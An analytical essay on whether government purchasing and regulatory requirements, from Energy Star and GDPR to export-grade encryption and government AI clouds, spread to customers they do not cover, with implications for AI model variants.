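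On April 21, 1993, President Clinton signed *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), an order that gave federal agencies 180 days to start ensuring that all the personal computers, monitors and printers they bought met the Energy Star requirements. Agencies could make exceptions case by case if no suitable machine was on sale, if it cost much more, or if it couldn't do the job. The order also required manufacturers to ship the machines with the sleep feature switched on. Its preamble described the government as the world's largest buyer of computer equipment and listed faster change in "standard computer equipment" as a goal, so the order was intended from the start to affect computers sold to other buyers too.

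By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 qualifying models were on sale and every major manufacturer had joined. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later evaluated the program in *Efficiency Improvements in U.S. Office Equipment* (Koomey, Cramer and colleagues, 1995), *Savings Potential of ENERGY STAR Voluntary Labeling Programs* (Webber and Brown) and *2006 Status Report Savings Estimates for the ENERGY STAR Voluntary Labeling Program* (Webber, Brown and colleagues, 2006). The table compares their estimates of how many new computers had the feature with their figures for how many Energy Star computers had it switched on.

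| Year | New computers that complied | Energy Star computers with sleep switched on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 15% | No figure | Koomey and colleagues |
| 1995 | 38% | About 10% as shipped | Koomey and colleagues |
| 1998 | 80% | About half | Webber and Brown |
| 2006 | 98% | Under 10% | Webber and colleagues |

Laser printers changed faster, from 10% of sales in 1993 to 90% in 1995.

### How much the order did

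All the Berkeley evaluations attribute much of the label's adoption to federal buying. Koomey and colleagues called the order a major reason for the rapid adoption, and Webber and colleagues wrote that labelled products came to dominate the market "largely due to" it. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues make the strongest claim, in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*. They write that manufacturers paid little attention to the label until the order, and that participation then "skyrocketed" almost overnight. By their account, companies hurried to keep their federal sales and to avoid falling behind with other buyers, whom they expected to follow the government.

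This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the evaluations all come from one laboratory working for the departments that ran the programme, and none compares the American market with a similar one that had no such order. The EPA had planned for the logo to appear on products about June 1993, and Clinton signed the order that April. Labelled products were therefore hardly ever on sale without a purchasing rule, so nobody can say how fast the label would have spread without one.

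*Incentives and Patterns of Joining the U.S. EPA ENERGY STAR Program* (Cohen, Cronin and colleagues, 2002) gives a different picture, based on a survey of 573 participating manufacturers, 29% of which replied. The main reason they gave for joining was to improve their environmental reputation, and those that joined mainly for government contracts tended to join later. But the survey covered makers of roofing, lighting and many other products as well as computers, it took place up to a decade after the events, and companies may prefer to say that they joined for the environment. I don't think it overturns the Berkeley account of computers, though it does suggest that the label itself had some appeal.

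The costs also fit the Berkeley account. Manufacturers told the EPA that they could add the feature to computers and monitors at negligible cost, and in a trade survey, Koomey and colleagues found no price difference between colour monitors with and without power management. In the decision rule, L (the loss from giving everyone the change) was therefore close to zero. Keeping a second line of desktops without a sleep mode would have saved nothing and added more models to stock. With a twentieth or a tenth of all sales at stake, the order was probably enough to make companies use a feature that was already available to them.

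### The switch that stayed off

All buyers got computers with the sleep feature, but it wasn't always turned on. Clinton's order called for machines delivered with the feature active. Energy Star's rules didn't require that until October 1995, and before then only a small fraction of Energy Star computers and monitors left the factory with it on. A private customer could therefore get the same computer as a federal agency, but with the feature off, and save no electricity.

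Even after 1995, owners could turn the feature off, and many did because the machine woke slowly or lost its connection to the office network. The figure of one half for 1998 is uncertain. Webber and Brown cite Koomey's work for it, but in the 1995 report it was an assumption about the future. When researchers later metered machines, they found the feature enabled on fewer than one in ten. Koomey and colleagues forecast savings of 17 terawatt-hours a year by 2010 if half of the computers and most other equipment had the feature on, but only about 10 if shipping practice did not change.

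Part of the remedy had to come from another company, Microsoft, which fixed many of the technical obstacles in later versions of Windows. In 2007 President Bush ordered agencies to use power management on their machines. A later review by ENERGY STAR found that power management was enabled on about 95% of office monitors but only 25% of office desktops. If customers are free to switch off an AI safeguard, a vendor may likewise ship it to everyone and find that few of them use it.

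The government tried the method again in July 2001, when Bush ordered agencies to buy devices that used no more than one watt on standby, or the lowest available level. Harris and colleagues describe how the Energy Department's purchasing programme turned the order into limits for each product. When few products could meet a limit, the programme delayed it by six to twelve months so that manufacturers could make the change in their next design. Harris and colleagues estimate the cost at $0 to $1 for a typical device. The programme's public list of low-standby products, which showed manufacturers their competitors' figures, grew from 80 products at the start of 2002 to nearly 1,500 a year later.

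About eighteen months after the order, people who worked on the programme forecast that after five years federal agencies would save about 230 gigawatt-hours a year and American consumers as a whole nearly 4,000. Most of the benefit would then have gone to people the order didn't cover. Because this was a forecast by people involved in the programme, it is better evidence of what the government hoped for than of what happened.

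### A secure Windows for the Air Force

The government had a similar opportunity in computer security. In 2006 the Air Force began to develop and test a standard software configuration with Microsoft, according to Route Fifty's *FDCC model branches out* (2008). Slides by Heitkamp (2007), the official in charge, describe it. The firewall was on, and ordinary users had no administrator rights, so neither they nor any malicious program they opened by accident could change the system itself. Hardware companies loaded the whole package onto new computers at the factory, and the Air Force updated it every quarter. It ran on more than 75 desktop and laptop models.

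The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, then extended the idea to the rest of the government. In March 2007 it told all agencies to plan for standard security settings on Windows XP and Vista, with a deadline of February 1, 2008, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2008), which writes much of the government's technical guidance. These settings became the Federal Desktop Core Configuration.

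Almost all of this consisted of settings, not changes to the code that Microsoft writes and ships. A setting is a value that the program looks up while it runs, such as whether the firewall is on or how long a password must be. Two computers with identical copies of Windows can behave quite differently because an administrator has changed a few hundred of these values. Windows also lets an organisation set them from a central server for every machine on its network. A federal version therefore required only a list of values and someone to apply them to the standard copy of Windows. The closest equivalent in an AI product is a system prompt or an account-level filter on top of shared weights.

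It's hard to name a default that Microsoft changed for the public because of the federal list. The firewall doesn't qualify, because Microsoft had already turned it on for everyone in 2004, with the second service pack for Windows XP. The rule on administrator rights mostly stayed with governments and companies. The first account on a home computer still has those rights, although since Vista the system asks for confirmation before a program uses them. The decision rule would predict this. An office worker who can't install a printer driver can call the help desk, but a family doesn't have one. Imposing the federal setting on every home would therefore have annoyed many customers, while keeping it separate took Microsoft very little effort.

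The vendor also influenced the buyer. NIST (2007) explains that the Defense Department made the Vista settings by adapting security guides that Microsoft had written with NIST, the National Security Agency and a defence computing agency. In 2009 Microsoft was working with the Defense Department to bring its public guide for Windows 7 and the coming federal settings together, ideally as one standard, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft, DOD Defining Windows 7 Security* (2009). Any bank, hospital or other organisation could choose to apply such a tested list of settings to its own machines, but someone who bought a laptop in a shop got no benefit from the list unless they went looking for it.

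One federal demand did concern code. InformationWeek's *White House Sets Single Security Configuration For Windows Computers* reports that software suppliers with contracts signed after June 30, 2007 had to deliver applications that worked on the standard configuration, and that programs for ordinary users had to run without administrator rights. Developers of many Windows programs at the time had assumed that the programs could write to any part of the system. A supplier has to fix this in the program itself, for instance by making it save files in the user's own folder, and then has little reason to keep selling the old version to anyone else.

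This part of the programme is the most likely to have reached other customers. But Vista, which went on sale to the public in January 2007, put much the same pressure on developers, because programs that needed administrator rights now interrupted every user with warnings. The federal rule and Vista came within months of each other, and I don't see a way to separate their effects.

### A signature about how software is made

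In September 2022, OMB's memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices, which are harder to split into versions for different customers. The practices came from a NIST framework and included protecting the computers on which developers build the software and checking the code for vulnerabilities. The White House approved a common form for the statement in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

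A company that builds its government and commercial products in the same place, with the same engineers, can hardly make only one of them securely. If the form had led a supplier to improve its process, every customer would have received better software. But a producer could sign for particular products instead of the whole company, which left some room to keep the two separate.

There is little sign that it changed much for suppliers that already took security seriously. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Steve Lipner, who heads the software security industry body SAFECode, writes that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements anyway. SAFECode complained that the form covered only some of the framework's practices. On Lipner's view, the largest suppliers signed for what they already did, and any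 effect would have been among weaker companies that had to improve before they could honestly sign. No one appears to have measured how many did so, or whether their commercial customers had fewer security flaws afterwards. A self-declaration makes this difficult to find out, because the signature looks the same whether the company changed its practices, already had them or exaggerated.

OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, too soon for it to settle the matter. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB's new memorandum called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also criticized the old policy for neglecting insecure hardware. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) notes that agencies may still use the form,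 but each now sets its own requirements.

That weakens the pressure for a single process. If agencies ask different questions, a supplier no longer has a large block of customers who want the same answer, and it may find it easier to do the extra work contract by contract. Before the withdrawal, the Trump administration had dropped a Biden-era plan to write the form into the government's general purchasing regulation, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts, and many in the industry took this as a sign that it disliked the requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a comment on a proposed AI purchasing clause, cites the episode as a cautionary example and warns that the clause would lead to "federal-only product forks".

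### Green city halls in California

None of these computer cases has a proper comparison group, but economists have measured a procurement spillover more carefully for buildings. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to be green. The cities relied on LEED, a US Green Building Council rating system that awards points for features such as energy and water efficiency. The policies applied only to municipal buildings, so private developers in the same cities could ignore LEED.

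A city that wants a green library probably has residents and companies who want green offices, so local taste could explain a rise in green private building. Simcoe and Toffel used three methods to address this. They matched cities that had a policy with similar cities that didn't. They used panel data, which follow the same places over several years, so that a lasting difference between two cities wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the policy. They also used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a city more likely to adopt the policy but don't otherwise affect what private developers build. If green private building also rises in cities that adopted the policy because of such a factor, local taste is a less likely explanation.

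*Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the policies raised private as well as public adoption of LEED and led local suppliers to invest in green-building expertise. The estimates assume that the instruments are unrelated to private demand, which no one can check completely. Some developers may also have expected the city to extend its rule to private buildings later, as the carmakers expected a safety law. Still, this is much better evidence than a rise in sales after a presidential order.

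The second result matters more for the present question. The city's own projects give local firms a reason to learn how the LEED rating works, which materials earn points and how to document them. Without those projects, a private developer may hesitate to ask for a LEED building because no local firm knows how to deliver one, and firms may hesitate to learn because no developer is asking. Once firms have learned, anyone in the area can hire them for that knowledge. The decision rule would predict no spread at all, because a city hall and a private office block are designed separately, and an architect can design one to LEED and the next to the legal minimum at no extra cost.

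This kind of spread depends on private demand. The city made LEED certification easier to buy, but developers who didn't want it could build as before. In AI, the closest parallel would be outside testers who learn to examine models under a government contract and then sell the same service to banks and hospitals. That could make testing cheaper and more common, but it wouldn't give a safer model to users whose supplier never hired the testers.

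### Export-grade encryption

Separate versions of web browsers left some customers with weaker encryption, whereas in the earlier examples other customers seemed only to miss an improvement. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a military good and restricted its export, so software companies that wanted to sell abroad had to weaken their products. Netscape, for example, offered an American edition of its browser with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and a determined attacker at the time could try every 40-bit key.

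This was a legal restriction rather than a purchasing condition, but the companies still had to choose between selling the weak version everywhere and building a variant. They built a variant because American customers wanted strong encryption and shortening the keys for the international edition cost very little. Even so, many Americans settled for the international edition, because downloading the American one required proof that they were entitled to it.

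A more serious problem came from the servers. American websites had to work with foreign browsers, so the designers of the web's encryption protocol (now called TLS) included weak "export-grade" modes, and server software supported both weak and strong encryption. At the start of a connection, the browser and server agree on a mode that both can use. The government lifted most of the restrictions around 2000, and the foreign browsers that needed the weak modes disappeared over the following years. Much software still supported those modes, which seemed harmless because no modern browser requested them.

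In March 2015 researchers disclosed the FREAK flaw, which concerned RSA, a common method for setting up a secret key. An attacker between the two sides, for instance on a public wireless network, could ask the server for an export-grade RSA key of 512 bits. Bugs in several widely used browsers made them accept the short key even though they had not requested it. By then computers could break a key of that length with modest effort, so the attacker could read or alter the traffic.

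Two months later came Logjam, which did much the same to Diffie-Hellman, another method by which two computers agree on a secret over an open line. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the later journal version of their paper, describe it as a flaw in TLS itself. The security of Diffie-Hellman depends on a large prime number, and in the export-grade mode that number was only 512 bits long. The attack works as follows:

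1. The browser offers its usual strong modes, and the attacker changes the message so that it asks for the export-grade one.
2. The server, which still supports that mode, replies with a 512-bit prime.
3. The browser takes this for an ordinary, if rather short, prime, because nothing in the signed part of the reply gives away which mode the server thinks it is using.
4. The attacker works out the shared secret from the short prime and takes over the connection.

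Most of the work in the fourth step depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it against every server that shares that prime. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After spending a week preparing for a prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. This exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular websites that used encryption.

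The people at risk included Americans with up-to-date, full-strength browsers, whom the export rules were never meant to affect. They were exposed because the same servers and protocol supported both the weak and strong variants, and an attacker could tamper with the negotiation that chose between them. Bhargavan, one of the researchers, said in a talk that obsolete cryptography can cause harm decades later.

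The danger that a less restricted variant of an AI model poses to other people therefore depends on how it is separated from the standard version. A variant that runs on its own servers, with its own accounts, is difficult for an outsider to reach. If the same service answers every customer and a single account flag turns the safeguards off, anyone who can forge or steal that flag gets the less restricted version, and the danger lasts until someone removes the option. With Logjam, browser makers removed the weak option on their side by refusing short primes from any server.

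## Privacy rights after the GDPR

In the 1990s, Netscape asked users to show they were American before letting them download the version of its browser with strong encryption. By 2018, a website could estimate a visitor's country from their IP address and choose a version before the page loaded. On May 25 of that year, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and companies far outside Europe had to decide whether to treat Europeans differently from everyone else.

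The GDPR governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company may collect or use such data only on one of several legal grounds, of which the person's consent is the most familiar. Consent counts only if the company has clearly described each use it intends, and people can withdraw it at any time. They can also find out what data the company holds on them, have it correct errors and delete data it no longer needs, and take a copy to a rival service. Companies may collect only the data they need. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, note that the maximum fine for a privacy violation used to range from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. The GDPR raised it to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

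The GDPR is a law, so it puts more pressure on companies than a customer usually can. A company that won't follow it has to stop serving Europe. A few did, including the Los Angeles Times, which blocked European readers. Most companies wanted to stay, so they had to choose between offering one version of their service to everyone and making a separate version for Europe.

The GDPR didn't require companies to protect all their users everywhere. It applies to companies based in the EU wherever their users are, and to companies elsewhere when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. It doesn't apply when someone in the United States uses an American website. If that user gained protection because of the GDPR, the requirement had spread beyond the people the law covers.

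### Microsoft and Facebook

Four days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft (2018) announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights to all its consumer customers worldwide. In a follow-up post, Microsoft (2018) reported that about two million people in the United States had used its privacy dashboard to manage their data between May and September, more than in any other country. The dashboard was older than the GDPR, so not all of this use was a response to the new rights. In November 2019 Microsoft said it would also honour the rights in a new Californian privacy law throughout the United States.

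Facebook's users outside the United States and Canada, almost 1.9 billion people, had agreed to terms with its Irish subsidiary. The GDPR covers an EU-based company's handling of data from anywhere, so a user in Brazil might have been able to invoke it. Reuters' *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach* (2018) reported that the company would keep only its European users under the Irish terms and move the others to terms with its American parent. Facebook could do this by changing its contracts, without changing any software.

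Facebook played down the move. It said it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised to follow the European law globally "in spirit", according to AAP's *Facebook user terms limit EU privacy law* (2018), an Australian news agency report. Associated Press' *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018) reported more precisely that Facebook offered everyone the same settings and controls but did not promise everyone European-style rights. A company can remove a setting when it likes, but a user can ask a regulator or a court to enforce a legal right.

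Even the settings differed in at least one case. In April 2018 Facebook said that it would use face recognition only for people who had turned the feature on. That was true in the EU, but the feature was already on for many Americans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, included this among the allegations in a complaint that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019. A voluntary promise can therefore acquire some legal force, because American law punishes companies that break their promises to consumers.

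The two companies' business models probably explain much of the difference. Facebook earned nearly all its revenue from advertising that relied on personal data, whereas Microsoft earned most of its from software and cloud services. In the decision rule, L (the loss from giving everyone the change) was much larger for Facebook.

### What websites promised Americans

Legal scholars had long expected most companies to respond as Microsoft did. In 2000 Gregory Shaffer predicted that businesses would find it hard to run one set of data practices for Europeans and another for Americans. Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, tested this idea on privacy policies, in which websites describe what they do with data. Policies are an imperfect measure of conduct, but outsiders can read them, and a company that breaks its own policy risks a case like Facebook's.

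He collected the policies of 693 websites, roughly once a week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States and belonged to companies outside the EU. The other 336 served Germany or the United Kingdom, which was then still in the EU. The American policies changed far more when the GDPR took effect than at any other time in the period. In the two weeks around that date, new text made up almost 20% of the average policy.

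But users who see a new policy don't necessarily get new rights. Pinterest showed all its users the same revised policy, but it limited access, correction, deletion and the other GDPR rights to users in Europe. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites but not on its American one. To find out how common this was, Frankenreiter compared the April and October 2018 policies of a random sample of 246 sites whose policies had been coded by hand. The coding recorded whether a policy granted each of nine items required by the GDPR, seven of them user rights, to everyone, to Europeans only or to nobody.

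| Policies, October 2018 | Average score out of 9 | Sites meeting more than half of the items |
|---|---|---|
| 96 European sites | 6.13 | 73 |
| 150 American sites, for European users | 2.98 | 52 |
| The same 150 sites, for American users | 1.23 | 10 |

Of the 150 American sites, 58 promised Europeans more than they promised Americans. Most of the sites that strengthened their policies withheld some of the benefit from Americans.

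Some companies gave all their users the same protection, and Frankenreiter tested whether they did so to avoid the cost of running two systems. He examined the 70 American sites that had improved their policies for at least some users. If cost were the reason, sites with a larger share of European visitors should be more likely to offer one standard, because they have fewer other users from whom they could profit by offering weaker protection. Small sites should also be more likely to do so, because they have fewer users over whom to spread the fixed cost of a second system. But the share of European visitors made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to offer equal protection. In his model, a shopping site with about 22 million visits a month had a 24% chance of offering it, and one with 113 million had a 40% chance. A dating or adult site with 22 million visits had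 an 81% chance.

Frankenreiter therefore concludes that the cost-driven California effect is largely missing from data privacy. Dating sites have no obvious difficulty telling Europeans from Americans, but their customers care a lot about discretion. The largest companies may have wanted to reassure the public or to persuade American lawmakers that no new law was needed. In both cases the company expects to gain from the stricter standard, so L is small or even negative. The evidence about motives is only suggestive because it comes from just 70 sites, but the gap between what Europeans and Americans received is harder to dispute.

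A voluntary extension is also easy to withdraw. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their personal information. By January 2019 its policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

The main evidence on the other side comes from Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), who also coded policies by hand for *Filling the Void*. They found that 75% of the firms in their sample used the same policy for their American and European websites, and they think the cost of following two standards explains it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a single policy can still grant different rights to different readers, as Pinterest's did. Frankenreiter's sample is also limited to very popular sites. The two studies still disagree about firms' motives.

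### What websites stopped loading

Peukert and colleagues measured how websites behave rather than what they promise. When a browser opens a page, it usually also fetches material from other companies' servers, such as advertisements, fonts, videos, or scripts that count visitors. Each of these companies can use the request to collect data about the user, and many store a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later. The researchers followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains that each one contacted, which averaged 15.6.

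They sorted the sites by where the company was based and whether it served an EU audience. They then estimated how much the number of domains fell immediately after the GDPR took effect, allowing for the earlier upward trend.

| Company based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
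| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for spread, since these companies had no legal duty to change. The effect was small, about one fewer outside domain for every three sites, and by November 2018 sites in this group contacted more outside domains than before the law. Their use of cookies returned to its old level by October, then fell again around the time Apple and Mozilla released browsers with stronger protection against tracking.

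Peukert and colleagues had no group of websites that the GDPR could not have influenced, so they are cautious about attributing the drop to the law. They found no significant change among piracy sites, which ignore the law, and this makes a general technical cause less likely. Some companies in the last row may also have misjudged whether the law applied to them, because in 2018 nobody knew exactly when a foreign website counted as serving Europeans. A company that cut its trackers out of caution would look the same in the data as one that wanted to avoid running two versions of its site.

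### Shared code and separate rights

Frankenreiter and Peukert and colleagues reached different conclusions partly because Frankenreiter studied privacy policies, while Peukert and colleagues studied the outside services that websites use. A company can easily restrict a right to deletion by checking where the user lives when a request arrives and refusing if the law doesn't apply. Changing a notice or moving users to another subsidiary's terms takes only legal work. But an outside service is part of the page's code, and in 2018 many sites sent the same code to all their visitors. If a site's owner removed an analytics script because of the GDPR, visitors in Texas lost it too, unless the owner built a way to load it only for them. Frankenreiter himself notes that changes to a site's structure or design are harder to confine to one group of users, and that a study of policies would miss them.

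Company size also mattered. Peukert and colleagues found that the drop came mostly from less popular websites, with little sign of it among the thousand most visited. A small site has less reason to pay for a system that treats visitors differently, so it removes the service for everyone.

More recent measurements suggest that many popular sites now have such a switch. *RegTrack* (Prasad, Vora and colleagues, 2026) opened the same 743 popular websites from eight places at the same time. In Chrome, before the visitor clicked anything, the sites contacted an average of 9.3 advertising and tracking domains when opened from France and 48.5 when opened from Ohio. After the visitor accepted all cookies, the averages were 33.9 and 56.2. The gap didn't depend only on consent banners, which ask visitors to accept or refuse tracking. Sites without a detectable banner contacted 8 to 10 such domains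 when opened from EU locations and 37 to 58 when opened from elsewhere. The visitor's location mattered more than the country where the site was hosted.

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) found a similar pattern across 525 globally popular sites visited from ten countries. The sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when opened from an EU country. However, 28% showed a consent banner in all ten countries, which the researchers regard as a moderate Brussels effect. They describe European law as mainly a "Brussels shield", which protects people in Europe from practices that continue elsewhere.

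These snapshots are consistent with the small drop in 2018. Peukert and colleagues compared websites before and after the law, while the 2026 studies compared countries on the same date and looked only at popular sites. A site could have removed a few services for everyone in 2018 and still load five times as many trackers in Ohio as in France today. But the newer studies weaken the idea that tracking code is naturally indivisible. Outside companies now sell ready-made consent tools, so a website doesn't have to build its own system for handling different laws.

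Some companies treat users differently by location even where the law doesn't permit it. The GDPR requires European websites to protect their American visitors too, but *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) reports that 139 of 1,003 EU websites (13.9%) showed American visitors a different cookie banner design from the one Europeans saw, or no banner at all.

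### Google's search results

One regulator tried to make a company apply a European right to everyone. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, for example because the information is out of date. The pages stay online. Google removed such links from its European sites, including google.fr, but anyone could still find them on google.com.

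The French data protection authority (CNIL) ordered Google to remove the links from every version of its search engine, and in 2016 it fined the company €100,000 for refusing. Google offered instead to hide the links from anyone searching from the complainant's country, whichever version of the site they used. CNIL did not think this was enough, because people elsewhere would still see the links and a determined user in France could disguise their location.

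In *Google v CNIL*, decided on September 24, 2019, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not require a search engine to remove links worldwide. Google must remove them from its versions for all EU member states and, where necessary, prevent or at least seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions. A national authority may still order worldwide removal after weighing the person's privacy against other people's freedom of information.

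Bradford had used Google as her example of a company that could not easily separate its European data from the rest. In this case, however, Google argued for separation and had a working method. It also had much to lose from a single standard, since worldwide removal would have let one region's law determine what people everywhere could find. Frankenreiter warns in an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the costs that might lead Google to protect an American's privacy could also lead companies to apply another country's censorship everywhere. If vendors can separate their users at low cost, both good and bad requirements stay local.

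### What this predicts for software served online

A vendor that runs its software on its own servers can change the software's behavior for each user, at each request. It knows roughly where the user is and often has an account and a payment record too. F, the cost of a separate version, is then very low for anything the software can look up while it runs, such as which notice to show, how long to keep a record or whether to load a tracker. For these features, the GDPR cases suggest that vendors will apply a requirement only to the people it protects, even when the penalty for ignoring it is 4% of worldwide turnover.

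A purchasing requirement should spread even less, because the vendor already knows which accounts belong to the buyer. If a ministry's contract requires the vendor to delete officials' conversations after thirty days, or never to train on them, the vendor can apply that rule only to the ministry's accounts and keep its usual practice for the public.

There are two kinds of exception. First, a vendor may extend the requirement to all users because it expects to gain from doing so, as Microsoft and the dating sites apparently did. Large and closely watched companies seem more likely to do this, and most makers of leading models are both, but the Airbnb case shows that such a vendor can change its mind within a year. Second, the requirement may change something that all users share, which was the page code for a website in 2018 and is the weights for a model. The history of trackers suggests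 that this kind of spread can fade. A vendor that keeps losing money because of a shared restriction has a continuing reason to build a way to turn it off for other users, and needs to build it only once. However, a second set of pretrained weights costs far more than a second way of loading a web page, so the spread should fade much more slowly for weights.

### The case for shared engineering

Defenders of the Brussels effect can reply that all these studies examine the parts of a product that users can see. To delete one person's data on request, a company has to list every database that holds it, decide who may open each one, and write software that can find and erase the records. A company that does this for Europeans will usually do it for the whole system, because the same databases hold everybody's records. Americans may then get better security and fewer forgotten copies of their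 data without any new right appearing in a privacy policy.

Microsoft had 1,600 engineers working on the GDPR, according to WinBuzz's *Microsoft expands GDPR data privacy tools worldwide*, a technology news report. Once they had built tools for Europeans to see and delete their data, letting Americans use the same tools took comparatively little extra work. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that European standards spread more often at firms with a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that compliance professionals carry norms and resources between offices in different countries. They found no support for the rival explanation that firms extended the standards because they feared penalties if a European fell under the American policy.

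This is a serious reply, and Frankenreiter can't refute it because he didn't observe companies' internal systems. His interviews offer a little evidence against one version of it, that companies quietly grant Americans the rights their policies reserve for Europeans. Every privacy professional he asked dismissed that idea. The tracking studies point the same way. In 2026, after eight years of adapting to the GDPR, popular websites still sent advertisers far more data about visitors in Ohio than about visitors in France.

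The shared work therefore seems to lower the cost of protecting everyone, but it doesn't determine whether a company will do so. Microsoft had little to lose, so the lower cost may have been decisive. A company that depends on advertising has the same tools but also a reason not to offer them. Its American users may benefit from a better-organised database, but they can't make the company delete their records unless it chooses to offer that right or a law such as California's requires it.

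## Government clouds and the models that run in them

A company can follow European privacy law in a shared system by checking who is making each request. US agencies with sensitive data have often wanted more separation. For more than a decade, they have bought government clouds, which often have their own accounts, staff and data centres. When AI developers began selling to these agencies, they had to make their models work in these clouds.

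Some of the separation comes from rules about who may see the data. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for example, restrict technical information about weapons. Showing it to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so a cloud provider with engineers around the world has to keep many of them away from it. Amazon opened AWS GovCloud in 2011 partly for customers bound by these rules. It has its own accounts and two American locations, and US citizens operate it. Microsoft's Azure Government, which opened for general use in 2014, also keeps data in the United States and relies on screened American staff. For office software, Microsoft runs the Government Community Cloud (GCC), a stricter version called GCC High and a third for the Pentagon.

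### How FedRAMP approves a cloud service

Agencies also need evidence that a service is secure. The main programme for this, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), began with a December 2011 memorandum (OMB, 2024). FedRAMP was meant to stop agencies from repeating each other's reviews, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

A provider first chooses a level (Low, Moderate or High) based on how much harm a breach or outage could do. Resilient Cyber's *Modernizing FedRAMP* explains that each level has a baseline of security controls from a NIST catalogue. The current baselines contain 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High, covering areas such as logins, encryption, staff access and record-keeping. An independent assessor tests the service against these controls, and a federal agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then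 rely on the same assessment, a goal that Federal News Network's *OMB's new FedRAMP policy takes aim at the pain points* describes as "authorize once and use many". According to OMB, agencies had reused approvals hundreds of times across more than 300 services by 2024.

After approval, the provider must keep monitoring the service and report significant changes, as Anthropic did when it added its programming tool, Claude Code, to its government product. The Pentagon has its own further levels, with IL4 and IL5 covering sensitive but unclassified work and IL6 covering work classified as secret.

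These controls protect the data that goes into a model and the computers that run it, but they don't test whether the model will help someone make a weapon. *Claude for government*, Anthropic's guide to its public-sector products, explains that FedRAMP and the Pentagon's levels certify cloud services, whereas AI models are "software components". A model can therefore run in a FedRAMP High environment without changes to its weights. It may still have to wait for approval, because Amazon authorises each Claude model in GovCloud separately.

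### How far government versions have lagged

The table compares release dates for five products.

| Product | Commercial customers | Government customers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, in an isolated Microsoft cloud for intelligence agencies | 14 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023 | December 2025, in GCC High | 25 months |
| Claude Code | May 2025 | July 2026, as a beta in Claude for Government | 14 months |
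| Claude models in Microsoft 365 Copilot | September 2025 | Announced for GCC in July 2026 | At least 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Early September 2026 | September 9, 2026, in Claude for Government | About a week |

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for programs such as Word and Outlook, arrived in GCC High without some of the features commercial customers had. Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft makes Copilot available to secure cloud customers* (2025) reported that GPT-5, image generation and a tool for running code would follow in the first half of 2026. Commercial users had received GPT-5 in August 2025. *Anthropic models coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Government Community Cloud* (2026) shows that GCC customers also had to wait for a choice of models, which they at first got only in some parts of Copilot.

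Amazon's cloud had a similar problem in its early years of offering Claude through Bedrock, a service for running AI models from several developers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic's Claude Models Achieve FedRAMP and DoD Authorization in Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku as the newly approved models. Anthropic had already released a second version of 3.5 Sonnet to commercial customers. An agency that runs older weights than commercial customers has a variant, even if nobody set out to build one. If the developer has since fixed a weakness in the model's refusals, the agency has to wait for that fix too.

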